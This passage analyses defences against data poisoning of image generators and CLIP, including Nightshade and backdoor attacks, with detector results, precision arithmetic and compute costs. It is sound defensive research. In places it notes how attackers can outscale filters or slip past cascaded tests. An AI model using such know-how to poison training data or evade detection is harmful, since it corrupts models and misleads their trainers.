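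A detector could average the gradients over all new pictures of a concept. In a clean model that has finished training, gradients from the kind of dog pictures it trained on should roughly cancel. If the new dog pictures have a large average gradient, training on them would change what the model has learned about dogs. The cause could be an attack or a real change in what people post.

Some detectors for image classifiers compare gradients within groups. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the spread of gradient directions in each class to identify the class under attack, then separates the poisons from the clean examples in that class. This requires a fixed list of classes, which web captions don't provide. To find backdoor poisons with correct labels, *PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) tracks how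 each example changes the model's weights during training. That is closer to what a defence against Nightshade needs, but it still targets backdoors.

### Loss at particular denoising steps

Averaging the loss over all denoising steps may hide a poison that affects only some of them. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies poisons against textual inversion, which teaches a finished generator a new word from a few pictures by training only that word's features. To see which steps the poisons affect, the researchers computed Stable Diffusion 1.5's loss at 21 evenly spaced steps on clean and poisoned versions of 1,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic.

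| Denoising step | Loss on clean pictures | Change caused by the poison |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | Highest | None |
| Lower-middle steps | Falling | Higher loss |
| High steps | Close to 0 | None |

Timesteps at either end of the range can't reveal much about a poison. At t = 0, the latent contains no noise, so the network has no information about which ε the program drew. Its best prediction is zero, which makes the loss the squared length of ε, whatever the picture shows. At the largest t, the input is almost pure noise, and the network only has to return it.

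The poison in this test, ADM+, directly maximises the loss, so the higher values are no surprise. Nightshade works differently, but a small extension of the group's mathematics suggests where to look for it. Styborski and colleagues approximate the latents by a bell curve. Suppose each entry has a variance of 1, the caption makes the network expect the average μ_dog, and the picture's features actually come from a curve around μ_cat. The mistake adds

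ᾱ_t · (1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖μ_cat − μ_dog‖²

to the expected loss. This is zero at both ends and largest at ᾱ_t = 0.5, where it equals a quarter of the squared distance. At ᾱ_t = 0.95 or 0.05, it is only about a twentieth. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the peak comes roughly a third of the way through the steps.

Real latents don't follow a simple bell curve, and a real network can partly recognise the cat at low noise, which would shift the most revealing steps towards higher noise. But measuring every picture at the same few middle steps, with the same noise, should still separate poisons better than an average that includes both ends of the noise range. Styborski and colleagues did not build a detector, so they report no recall or false-positive rate to compare with Nightshade's 47% and 10%.

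Their defence experiments suggest that lower steps alone may not be enough. They trained new words using only steps from 600 to 1,000, then scored how closely the generated pictures resembled the clean originals, with higher scores meaning a closer resemblance.

| Training pictures | All steps | Steps 600 and above | JPEG compression, then steps 600 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
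| ADM+, which raises the loss | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| ADM−, which lowers the loss | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Encoder attack | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The encoder attack is the most similar to Nightshade, since it moves a picture's latent towards another picture's. Skipping the lower steps barely helped against it, so much of its effect must remain at higher steps. But the group's gradient measurements show that textual inversion learns mainly at lower steps from these poisons too, so a detector should probably cover both ranges.

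A filter that removes high-loss images can miss ADM−, which makes pictures easier for the model to denoise but still reduced the score from 0.46 to 0.33. A Nightshade attacker could also add a term that keeps the loss low, though this might weaken the poison, since ADM− did less damage than ADM+.

### Poisons that a model learns unusually fast

A poison that has a high loss on a clean model can have a low loss once a model starts training on it. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses this to find backdoors in image classifiers. A trigger is easier to learn than the varied appearance of real objects, so the loss on poisoned pictures drops early. In tests with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss dropped faster at higher rates. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains that the method isolates low-loss examples early in training and later makes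 the model unlearn them.

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, saw the same pattern when they trained CLIP on poisoned web data. The CLIP scores of backdoored pairs rose much faster than those of clean pairs. They then flagged the highest-scoring 10% of pairs as suspects after different numbers of passes through the data. No one number of passes worked well for all three models, trained with 75, 300 and 1,000 poisons.

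In another test, they selected the 5,000 highest-scoring of 1.5 million pairs after the eighth pass. These included 368 of the 1,000 poisons, about 110 times as many as a random selection would. They then trained the model to unlearn the selected pairs, but the backdoor still worked 98.53% of the time. The selection had missed 632 poisons, far more than the attack needed, since 75 were enough for a 95% success rate in a larger dataset.

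The poisons in these tests had false captions. For backdoor poisons with truthful captions, Bansal and colleagues report only a check with a clean CLIP model, loosely similar to Nightshade's loss filter. They flagged the 10,000 pairs with the lowest CLIP scores out of about 3 million. This caught 65% of the poisons that combined a patch with a false caption, but only 3 of the 1,500 with truthful captions, compared with about five expected from random selection.

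### TellTale's loss trajectories

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, found that "learned faster" is not a reliable rule. With ordinary triggers, the loss on poisons stayed below the loss on clean pictures. With Narcissus, a backdoor attack that leaves labels correct, it was always higher. Their detector, TellTale, therefore looks for unusual patterns in either direction:

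1. It trains a model on the suspect data and records each example's loss after every pass.
2. It keeps only the part after the model has stopped improving, where the two groups differ most.
3. A small network compresses this series of losses.
4. A Fourier transform turns the result into a spectrum, as it does for the brightness of a picture.
5. A clustering algorithm groups similar spectra and flags the outliers.

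The paper's abstract gives a detection accuracy (recall) of at least 95.52% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.61% across all evaluations, but some results in the paper are outside those limits.

| Test | Poisons caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch, CIFAR-10 | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Spoken digits | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Estimating age from faces | 100% | 0.04% |
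| Poisons designed to resemble clean data | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| CIFAR-10 without poisons | Not applicable | 1.24% |

The Narcissus result matters most here because its poisons are correctly labeled. It rests on only 25 poisons, which is 0.05% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. TellTale caught about 24 of them but also flagged about 305 clean pictures, for a precision of 7%. For two other attacks, Gao and colleagues found that the classifier misclassified about 59% of the clean pictures TellTale had flagged, so difficult clean pictures cause false alarms here too.

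Gao and colleagues tested classifiers for images, sounds and text, and one model that estimates age. They did not test a text-to-image model, and detection would probably be harder with one. A diffusion model's loss changes with every random draw of the timestep t and noise ε, so a loss trajectory recorded during ordinary training would mostly reflect that randomness. The trainer would have to measure each picture's loss again after every pass, using the same timesteps and noise.

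TellTale also needs many passes over the training data. The CIFAR-10 models trained for 120 passes in most tests and for 400 with Narcissus, of which the detector used the last 23. A large generator may train on each picture only a few times, which would leave almost no trajectory to analyse.

A small update to a finished generator is a more realistic setting, because a trainer can repeat 100,000 pictures many times. Research on classifiers is mixed on whether poisons would stand out in this setting. *ASSET* (2023) reports that detectors lose much of their accuracy when a trainer fine-tunes a pretrained model instead of starting from scratch, because the poisons' features look more like those of clean examples. But TellTale caught 98.65% of poisons, with 0.75% false positives, after 30 passes of fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

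### Training on the poisons first

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes BaDLoss, a detector that records how the loss on each example changes during training. It compares these trajectories with those of examples known to be clean and removes the examples whose trajectories are anomalous. By then the model has already trained on the poisons, so the trainer has to discard it and train again on the remaining pictures. A loss filter with a clean reference model can run before training.

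For a large generator, that could mean paying for the training twice. A trainer could do the first run on a smaller model, but that model may respond to the poisons differently. For an update, the trainer can work on a copy of the finished generator and delete the copy afterwards.

After a trial update like this, the trainer could also test the copy on trusted dog pictures that are never used for training. If the update has trained the copy to generate cats for the prompt "dog", the loss on these pictures should rise. A rise wouldn't identify the individual poisons, but it would give the trainer a reason to inspect the new dog pictures before updating the real model.

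## What does detection cost across billions of images?

A detector that does well on a small test set can be of little use on a web dataset, where poisons are so rare that false alarms may outnumber them by thousands to one. Losing the clean images that are wrongly flagged is often a bigger drawback than the computing time. Many detectors use less computing power than the captioners that developers already run on the same images.

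### One poisoned concept among 600 million images

Suppose a dataset the size of LAION-Aesthetic holds 600 million images, and 240,000 of them show one concept. At the 2% dose, an attacker needs 4,800 poisons, or one for every 125,000 clean images in the dataset. The CLIP filter and the loss filter that Shan and colleagues tested each caught 47% of Nightshade poisons at a false-positive rate of 10%. On the whole dataset, either filter would sort the images as follows:

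| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 2,256 | 2,544 |
| Clean images | 60 million | 540 million |

Only about one flagged image in 26,600 is a poison. This is a calculation from a small test, not a measurement on a real crawl. But even if the test underestimated recall and the filter caught every poison, it would still flag 12,500 clean images for each one at the same false-positive rate.

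The filter weakens the attack, because the 2,544 remaining poisons are about 1.2% of the concept's 216,000 remaining clean pictures, below the 2% dose. But the attacker can get back to 2% by posting about 8,150 poisons instead of 4,800. At 94 seconds each, the extra poisons take less than four days to make on one graphics card, while the trainer loses 60 million clean images.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

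odds that a flagged image is a poison = odds before the test × recall / false-positive rate

Before the test, the odds that an image is a poison are 1 to 125,000, and a flag from this filter multiplies them by 4.7. For half of the flagged images to be poisons, a flag would have to multiply the odds by 125,000. At a recall of 47%, the filter could flag only about four of every million clean images.

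A curator could raise precision by flagging an image only if several filters agree. If the filters made independent errors and each multiplied the odds by 4.7, precision would pass 50% only with eight filters. Together they would flag about six clean images and 11 of the 4,800 poisons, so removing the flagged images would not affect the attack.

Precision improves if many people attack at once. If they targeted 1,000 concepts with 4,800 poisons each, the dataset would contain 4.8 million of them, and 3.6% of the images flagged by a single filter would be poisons. The trainer would still discard about 27 clean images for each poison caught.

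### Checking only the concept under attack

If the curator knows which concept is under attack, the filter has to check only that concept's images. It then flags the same 2,256 poisons but only 24,000 clean images, for a precision of about 9%. Narrowing the search doesn't weaken the attack any further, but it leaves the rest of the dataset intact.

The curator rarely knows which concept the attacker has targeted. One pipeline described earlier sorts its images under more than 280,000 tags, and the attacker can choose any of them. Checking every tag amounts to filtering the whole dataset, which flags the same 60 million clean images.

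The curator can narrow the search to concepts whose counts jump or that a trial model draws wrongly. For a few concepts, such as the names of artists known to use Nightshade, the curator could run a stricter filter without waiting for such a sign.

### What published precision figures assume

The much higher precisions that Shan and colleagues published, from 63% to 91%, come from test sets with a large share of poisons. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives that share, π:

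π / (1 − π) = precision / (1 − precision) × false-positive rate / recall

For the CLIP filter on Nightshade, the right-hand side is 0.63/0.37 × 0.10/0.47, or 0.36. Poisons therefore made up about 27% of the images. The table applies the same calculation to the other results and compares them with the dataset of 600 million.

| Filter and type of poison | Published precision | Poisons in the test set | Clean images flagged per poison caught, in 600 million |
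|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, Nightshade | 63% | 27% | 26,600 |
| Training loss, Nightshade | 73% | 37% | 26,600 |
| CLIP score, mismatched captions | 91% | 53% | 14,000 |

Even against mismatched captions, a precision of 91% becomes one poison in about 14,000 flagged images.

### How many clean images it takes to test a detector

LightShed caught nearly all Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones when Foerster and colleagues tested it, so it seems to avoid this problem. But its false-positive rate could still be above zero, because a limited test can miss rare false positives.

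If a detector's true false-alarm rate is f, the chance that n clean images all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so a test with no false alarms rules out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The next table applies the highest remaining rate to 600 million images with 4,800 poisons.

| Clean images tested without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Clean images flagged in 600 million | Precision |
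|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,800,000 | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 450,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 18,000 | 21% |
| 375,000 | 0.0008% | 4,800 | 50% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 600 | 89% |

These are worst cases, and LightShed may do much better. A company could check this cheaply because the test needs only clean images, and files saved before 2023 predate the public release of both Glaze and Nightshade. The sample should include many grainy, heavily textured and compressed pictures.

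Altered images may also be much more common than in the example. Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded over 8.8 million times combined, according to LightShed's website, and a detector for both tools is meant to catch every picture they have altered, whatever the concept. If 600,000 of the 600 million images were altered, a false-positive rate of 0.075% would give a precision of 57% instead of 1%. Downloads don't show how many altered pictures people posted, so the true share is unknown.

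### What it costs to scan a billion images

Developers measure computing in GPU-hours, or one graphics processor (GPU) running for an hour. For simplicity, the estimates below assume $3 per GPU-hour for all recent GPU models.

The best recent measurements are for recaptioning. In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) built an open dataset of about 100 million images and captioned it with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model. This took about 1,500 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, or 15,000 per billion images. In a speed test, the model wrote 56 short or 49 medium-length captions per second on one GPU, but the full run averaged only about 19 images per second per GPU. Longer captions and overhead may explain the gap, so a complete run is a safer basis for estimates than a speed test.

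Captioning takes more GPU time with larger models, longer captions and larger images. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 35 billion parameters to write 514.6 million much longer captions. This took about 12,700 GPU-hours on the H200, a newer GPU, or about 25,000 GPU-hours per billion captions. *LAION-BVD* (2026), a dataset of video frames, reports slower captioning at 720 pixels than at 256.

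Commercial captioners are much more expensive. Wu and colleagues give prices of $0.60 per 1,000 captions for Microsoft's service and $1.50 for Google's. At those rates, a billion captions would cost $600,000 and $1.5 million, respectively. Chandrasegaran and colleagues considered closed models "prohibitively expensive" even for 100 million images.

A developer who already recaptions every image can compare the old and new captions with almost no extra compute. A CLIP filter also needs almost no extra compute if the pipeline already calculates CLIP scores. If it doesn't, computing CLIP features for a billion images takes about 280 GPU-hours, assuming each GPU processes 1,000 images per second.

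The compute needed to search those features for outliers depends on the method. Huang and colleagues needed about one GPU-hour for 2.3 million image-caption pairs, or about 430 GPU-hours per billion, because they compared each image only with a random batch. Their method also requires training CLIP on the suspect data, which would take about 43,000 GPU-hours per billion pairs if compute grew in proportion to the data. Comparing every image with every other would take far more compute, since a billion images require about 190,000 times as many comparisons as 2.3 million do. Approximate search avoids most of these comparisons, but Chandrasegaran and colleagues still described it as computationally demanding for their 110 million images. They first ran it on samples of up to 3.4 million to predict how many images each threshold would remove. Curators could test a poison detector's threshold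 in the same way before a full run.

A small network that looks for a known tool's pixel pattern needs one pass per image. LightShed's developers don't give its speed in their summary. Assuming 200 images per second on one GPU, scanning a billion images would take about 1,400 GPU-hours, and the test on 375,000 clean images would take about half an hour. Repeating the scan for each new version of Nightshade would therefore be practical.

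Measuring training loss takes more computation because it requires running the generator. FLUX, for example, has 12 billion parameters and divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches. At roughly two operations per parameter for each patch, one measurement takes about 10¹⁴ operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs a quarter of a second per measurement, or 70,000 GPU-hours for a billion images. Averaging over ten draws of noise per image raises the total to about 700,000 GPU-hours.

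Computing a gradient takes about three times as long as computing the loss. At two bytes per parameter, FLUX's gradient for a single image would fill 24 gigabytes, so a detector would have to compress it heavily. A billion-parameter model working on 256-pixel images could compute the loss in about 360 GPU-hours per draw, but the smaller model might not respond to the poisons as the large generator does.

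Diffusion purification takes the most compute of the options. It adds noise to an image to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Wu and colleagues needed more than 26 days to purify 50,000 images on one TITAN RTX, an older GPU. At that speed, a billion images would take over 1,400 years on one card. The table's estimate is for a current GPU, assumed to be ten times as fast.

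| Processing a billion images | Basis for the estimate | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | Assumed speed | 280 | $800 |
| Outlier scores in random batches | Huang and colleagues, scaled up | 430 | $1,300 |
| Training CLIP for those scores | Huang and colleagues, scaled up | 43,000 | $130,000 |
| Small pixel detector | Assumed speed | 1,400 | $4,200 |
| Captions from a small model | Chandrasegaran and colleagues, scaled up | 15,000 | $45,000 |
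| Long captions from a larger model | Oh and colleagues, scaled up | 25,000 | $75,000 |
| Loss from a large generator, ten draws | Calculation | 700,000 | $2.1 million |
| Gradients from a large generator, one draw | Calculation | 210,000 | $630,000 |
| Diffusion purification | Wu and colleagues, scaled up | 1.2 million | $3.7 million |

Making 4,800 Nightshade poisons takes about 125 GPU-hours, or $375 at $3 per GPU-hour. A trainer can scan the dataset with a small detector for a similar amount per attack, if it spreads the cost over a dozen possible attacks, but a loss test on every image would cost more.

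### Running the cheap tests first

A trainer can save money with a cascade, in which each test examines only the images that the previous test flagged. The next example uses a billion images with 8,000 poisons, the same rarity as before. It assumes a hypothetical pixel detector that catches 90% of poisons and flags 1% of clean images. The loss test averages ten draws and has the 47% recall and 10% false-positive rate that Shan and colleagues measured. In the last row, the trainer starts with existing CLIP scores and sends only the lowest-scoring images to the next test, using a cutoff that would include 30% of clean images and, by the earlier bell-curve estimate, 75% of poisons. The calculation treats the tests' errors as independent.

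| Tests, in order | GPU-hours | Poisons flagged at the end | Clean images flagged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 700,000 | 3,760 | 100 million |
| Pixel detector, loss | 8,300 | 3,384 | 1 million |
| CLIP score, pixel detector, loss | 2,500 | 2,538 | 300,000 |

Putting the pixel detector first cuts the computing by almost 99% and loses only a tenth of the poisons that the loss test would have caught. Adding the CLIP test saves another 5,800 GPU-hours, worth about $17,000, but loses a quarter of the poisons still being caught, so it is probably not worth adding. Later tests can't recover a poison that an earlier test has marked as clean, so the first test should catch nearly all of them even if it flags many clean images.

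In this example, the loss test is hard to justify. The pixel detector alone would flag 7,200 poisons and 10 million clean images. Adding the loss test would keep 9 million of those clean images from being flagged, but it would also miss more than half of those poisons. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the trainer does with flagged images.

A cascade also lets the attacker choose which test to evade, because an image counts as a poison only if every test flags it. If a private version of Nightshade escapes the pixel detector, it never reaches the loss test. The trainer can avoid this by sending a random sample of unflagged images to the later tests, but a sample of one million would contain only about eight of the 8,000 poisons.

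The savings depend on how much the early stages remove. Chandrasegaran and colleagues filtered and deduplicated their images before captioning them, but this only cut the collection from 110.6 million to 101.3 million, saving about 8% of the captioning. Expensive tests become affordable once another method has singled out a concept. For example, measuring the loss ten times for each of 240,000 pictures takes about 170 GPU-hours, or $500.

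### Discarding flagged images

Deleting flagged images makes sense only if the poisons among them would do more harm than the clean images would do good. When one flagged image in 26,600 is a poison, each poison would have to do 26,600 times as much harm as a clean image does good. A poison in a successful attack might do that much harm, because a broken word affects every user who types it. But the filter in the example leaves enough poisons for a slightly larger attack to succeed, so the trainer may lose the clean images and still have a broken word.

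Developers who work hard to obtain their images are especially unlikely to accept such a loss. Chandrasegaran and colleagues used only permissively licensed images and removed duplicates cautiously, because replacements are hard to find. Their filters and deduplication removed 9.3 million images in total. A poison filter with a 10% false-positive rate would remove another 10 million.

With a precise detector, deleting the flagged images is the obvious choice. If LightShed flagged 4,800 poisons and 4,800 clean images, deleting them all would remove less than a thousandth of a percent of the clean data, too little to justify the effort of cleaning them.

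### Cleaning flagged images

When a detector wrongly flags a clean image, purifying the image does less harm than discarding it, because the trainer keeps a slightly worse copy. This makes purification attractive for detectors with many false positives, as long as the copies are good enough to train on.

Wu and colleagues used diffusion purification on a whole training set to protect the captioner from adversarial mislabelling. The captioner then mislabelled only 1.7% of the altered images, even though the attacker had designed the alterations to survive compression. But purification also made the captions of clean images less accurate. The captions' average CLIP score with the original images fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and a common cutoff of 0.2 would have discarded more than a quarter of the training set. A generator trained on the purified images and their captions produced noticeably worse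 images.

A trainer defending against Nightshade could caption the original image, which the captioner describes correctly, and train on the purified copy. This would avoid the damage to captions, but the loss of detail would still affect what the generator learns to draw. Purifying only flagged images would limit this effect, but a false-positive rate of 10% would still mean purifying 60 million of the 600 million images. On the older GPU, that would take about 85 years, or about 8 if the work ran ten times as fast.

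LightShed works more directly, estimating the perturbation and subtracting it, which should leave more of the picture intact. Foerster and colleagues report that this effectively removes Nightshade's poison. A later comparison was less favourable, though it used Mist, a different protection tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) taught a generator a new word from small sets of cat pictures and asked people to judge the results. In over 85% of pairs, participants preferred the image generated after training on unprotected pictures to the one generated after training on pictures that LightShed had cleaned.

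The same researchers found that ordinary image-editing models removed protective perturbations in eight case studies covering six schemes, none of them Nightshade. GPT-4o did best in the cat experiment, where participants judged its version a better depiction of a cat than LightShed's in at least 87% of pairs. The two user studies had only 15 and 6 participants, but the difference was large. An editing model needs no examples from the poisoning tool, so it could also work on a private version of the tool that LightShed has never encountered.

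An editing model redraws the picture, and the result can differ visibly from the original. The researchers used GPT-4o on only some of their images because of its price, and that price rules it out for millions of false alarms. Many pipelines also try to remove AI-generated images, so they might reject the redrawn picture.

A trainer can also make the generator's encoder less sensitive to perturbations. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* describes a method that requires extra training for the encoder but no separate purification of each image. The method treats every image the same way, so it produces no false alarms and the rarity of poisons doesn't matter. The researchers tested it on Nightshade by fine-tuning a generator on 10,000 images with different shares of poisoned images, which is far from a full training run. An attacker who obtained the encoder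 could also craft new poisons against it.

### Whether exclusion is enough for artists

Shan and colleagues point out that deleting the altered pictures still gives artists what they asked for. Cleaning the pictures does not, because LightShed makes them "usable again" for training, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. Martin and colleagues note that in some earlier purification experiments, people could not reliably tell the cleaned artworks from the unprotected originals.

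Whether a company is more likely to delete altered images or clean them depends on how valuable they are to it. If 600,000 of 600 million images are altered, deleting them removes 0.1% of the data, and few developers would miss 600,000 more pictures of dogs or beaches. Cleaning makes more sense when the pictures are hard to replace, as with an illustrator whose style appears nowhere else. A portfolio of 500 pictures would take about six hours to purify even on the older GPU. Artists with a distinctive style therefore have the most to lose from cleaning, and also the strongest reason to use Nightshade.
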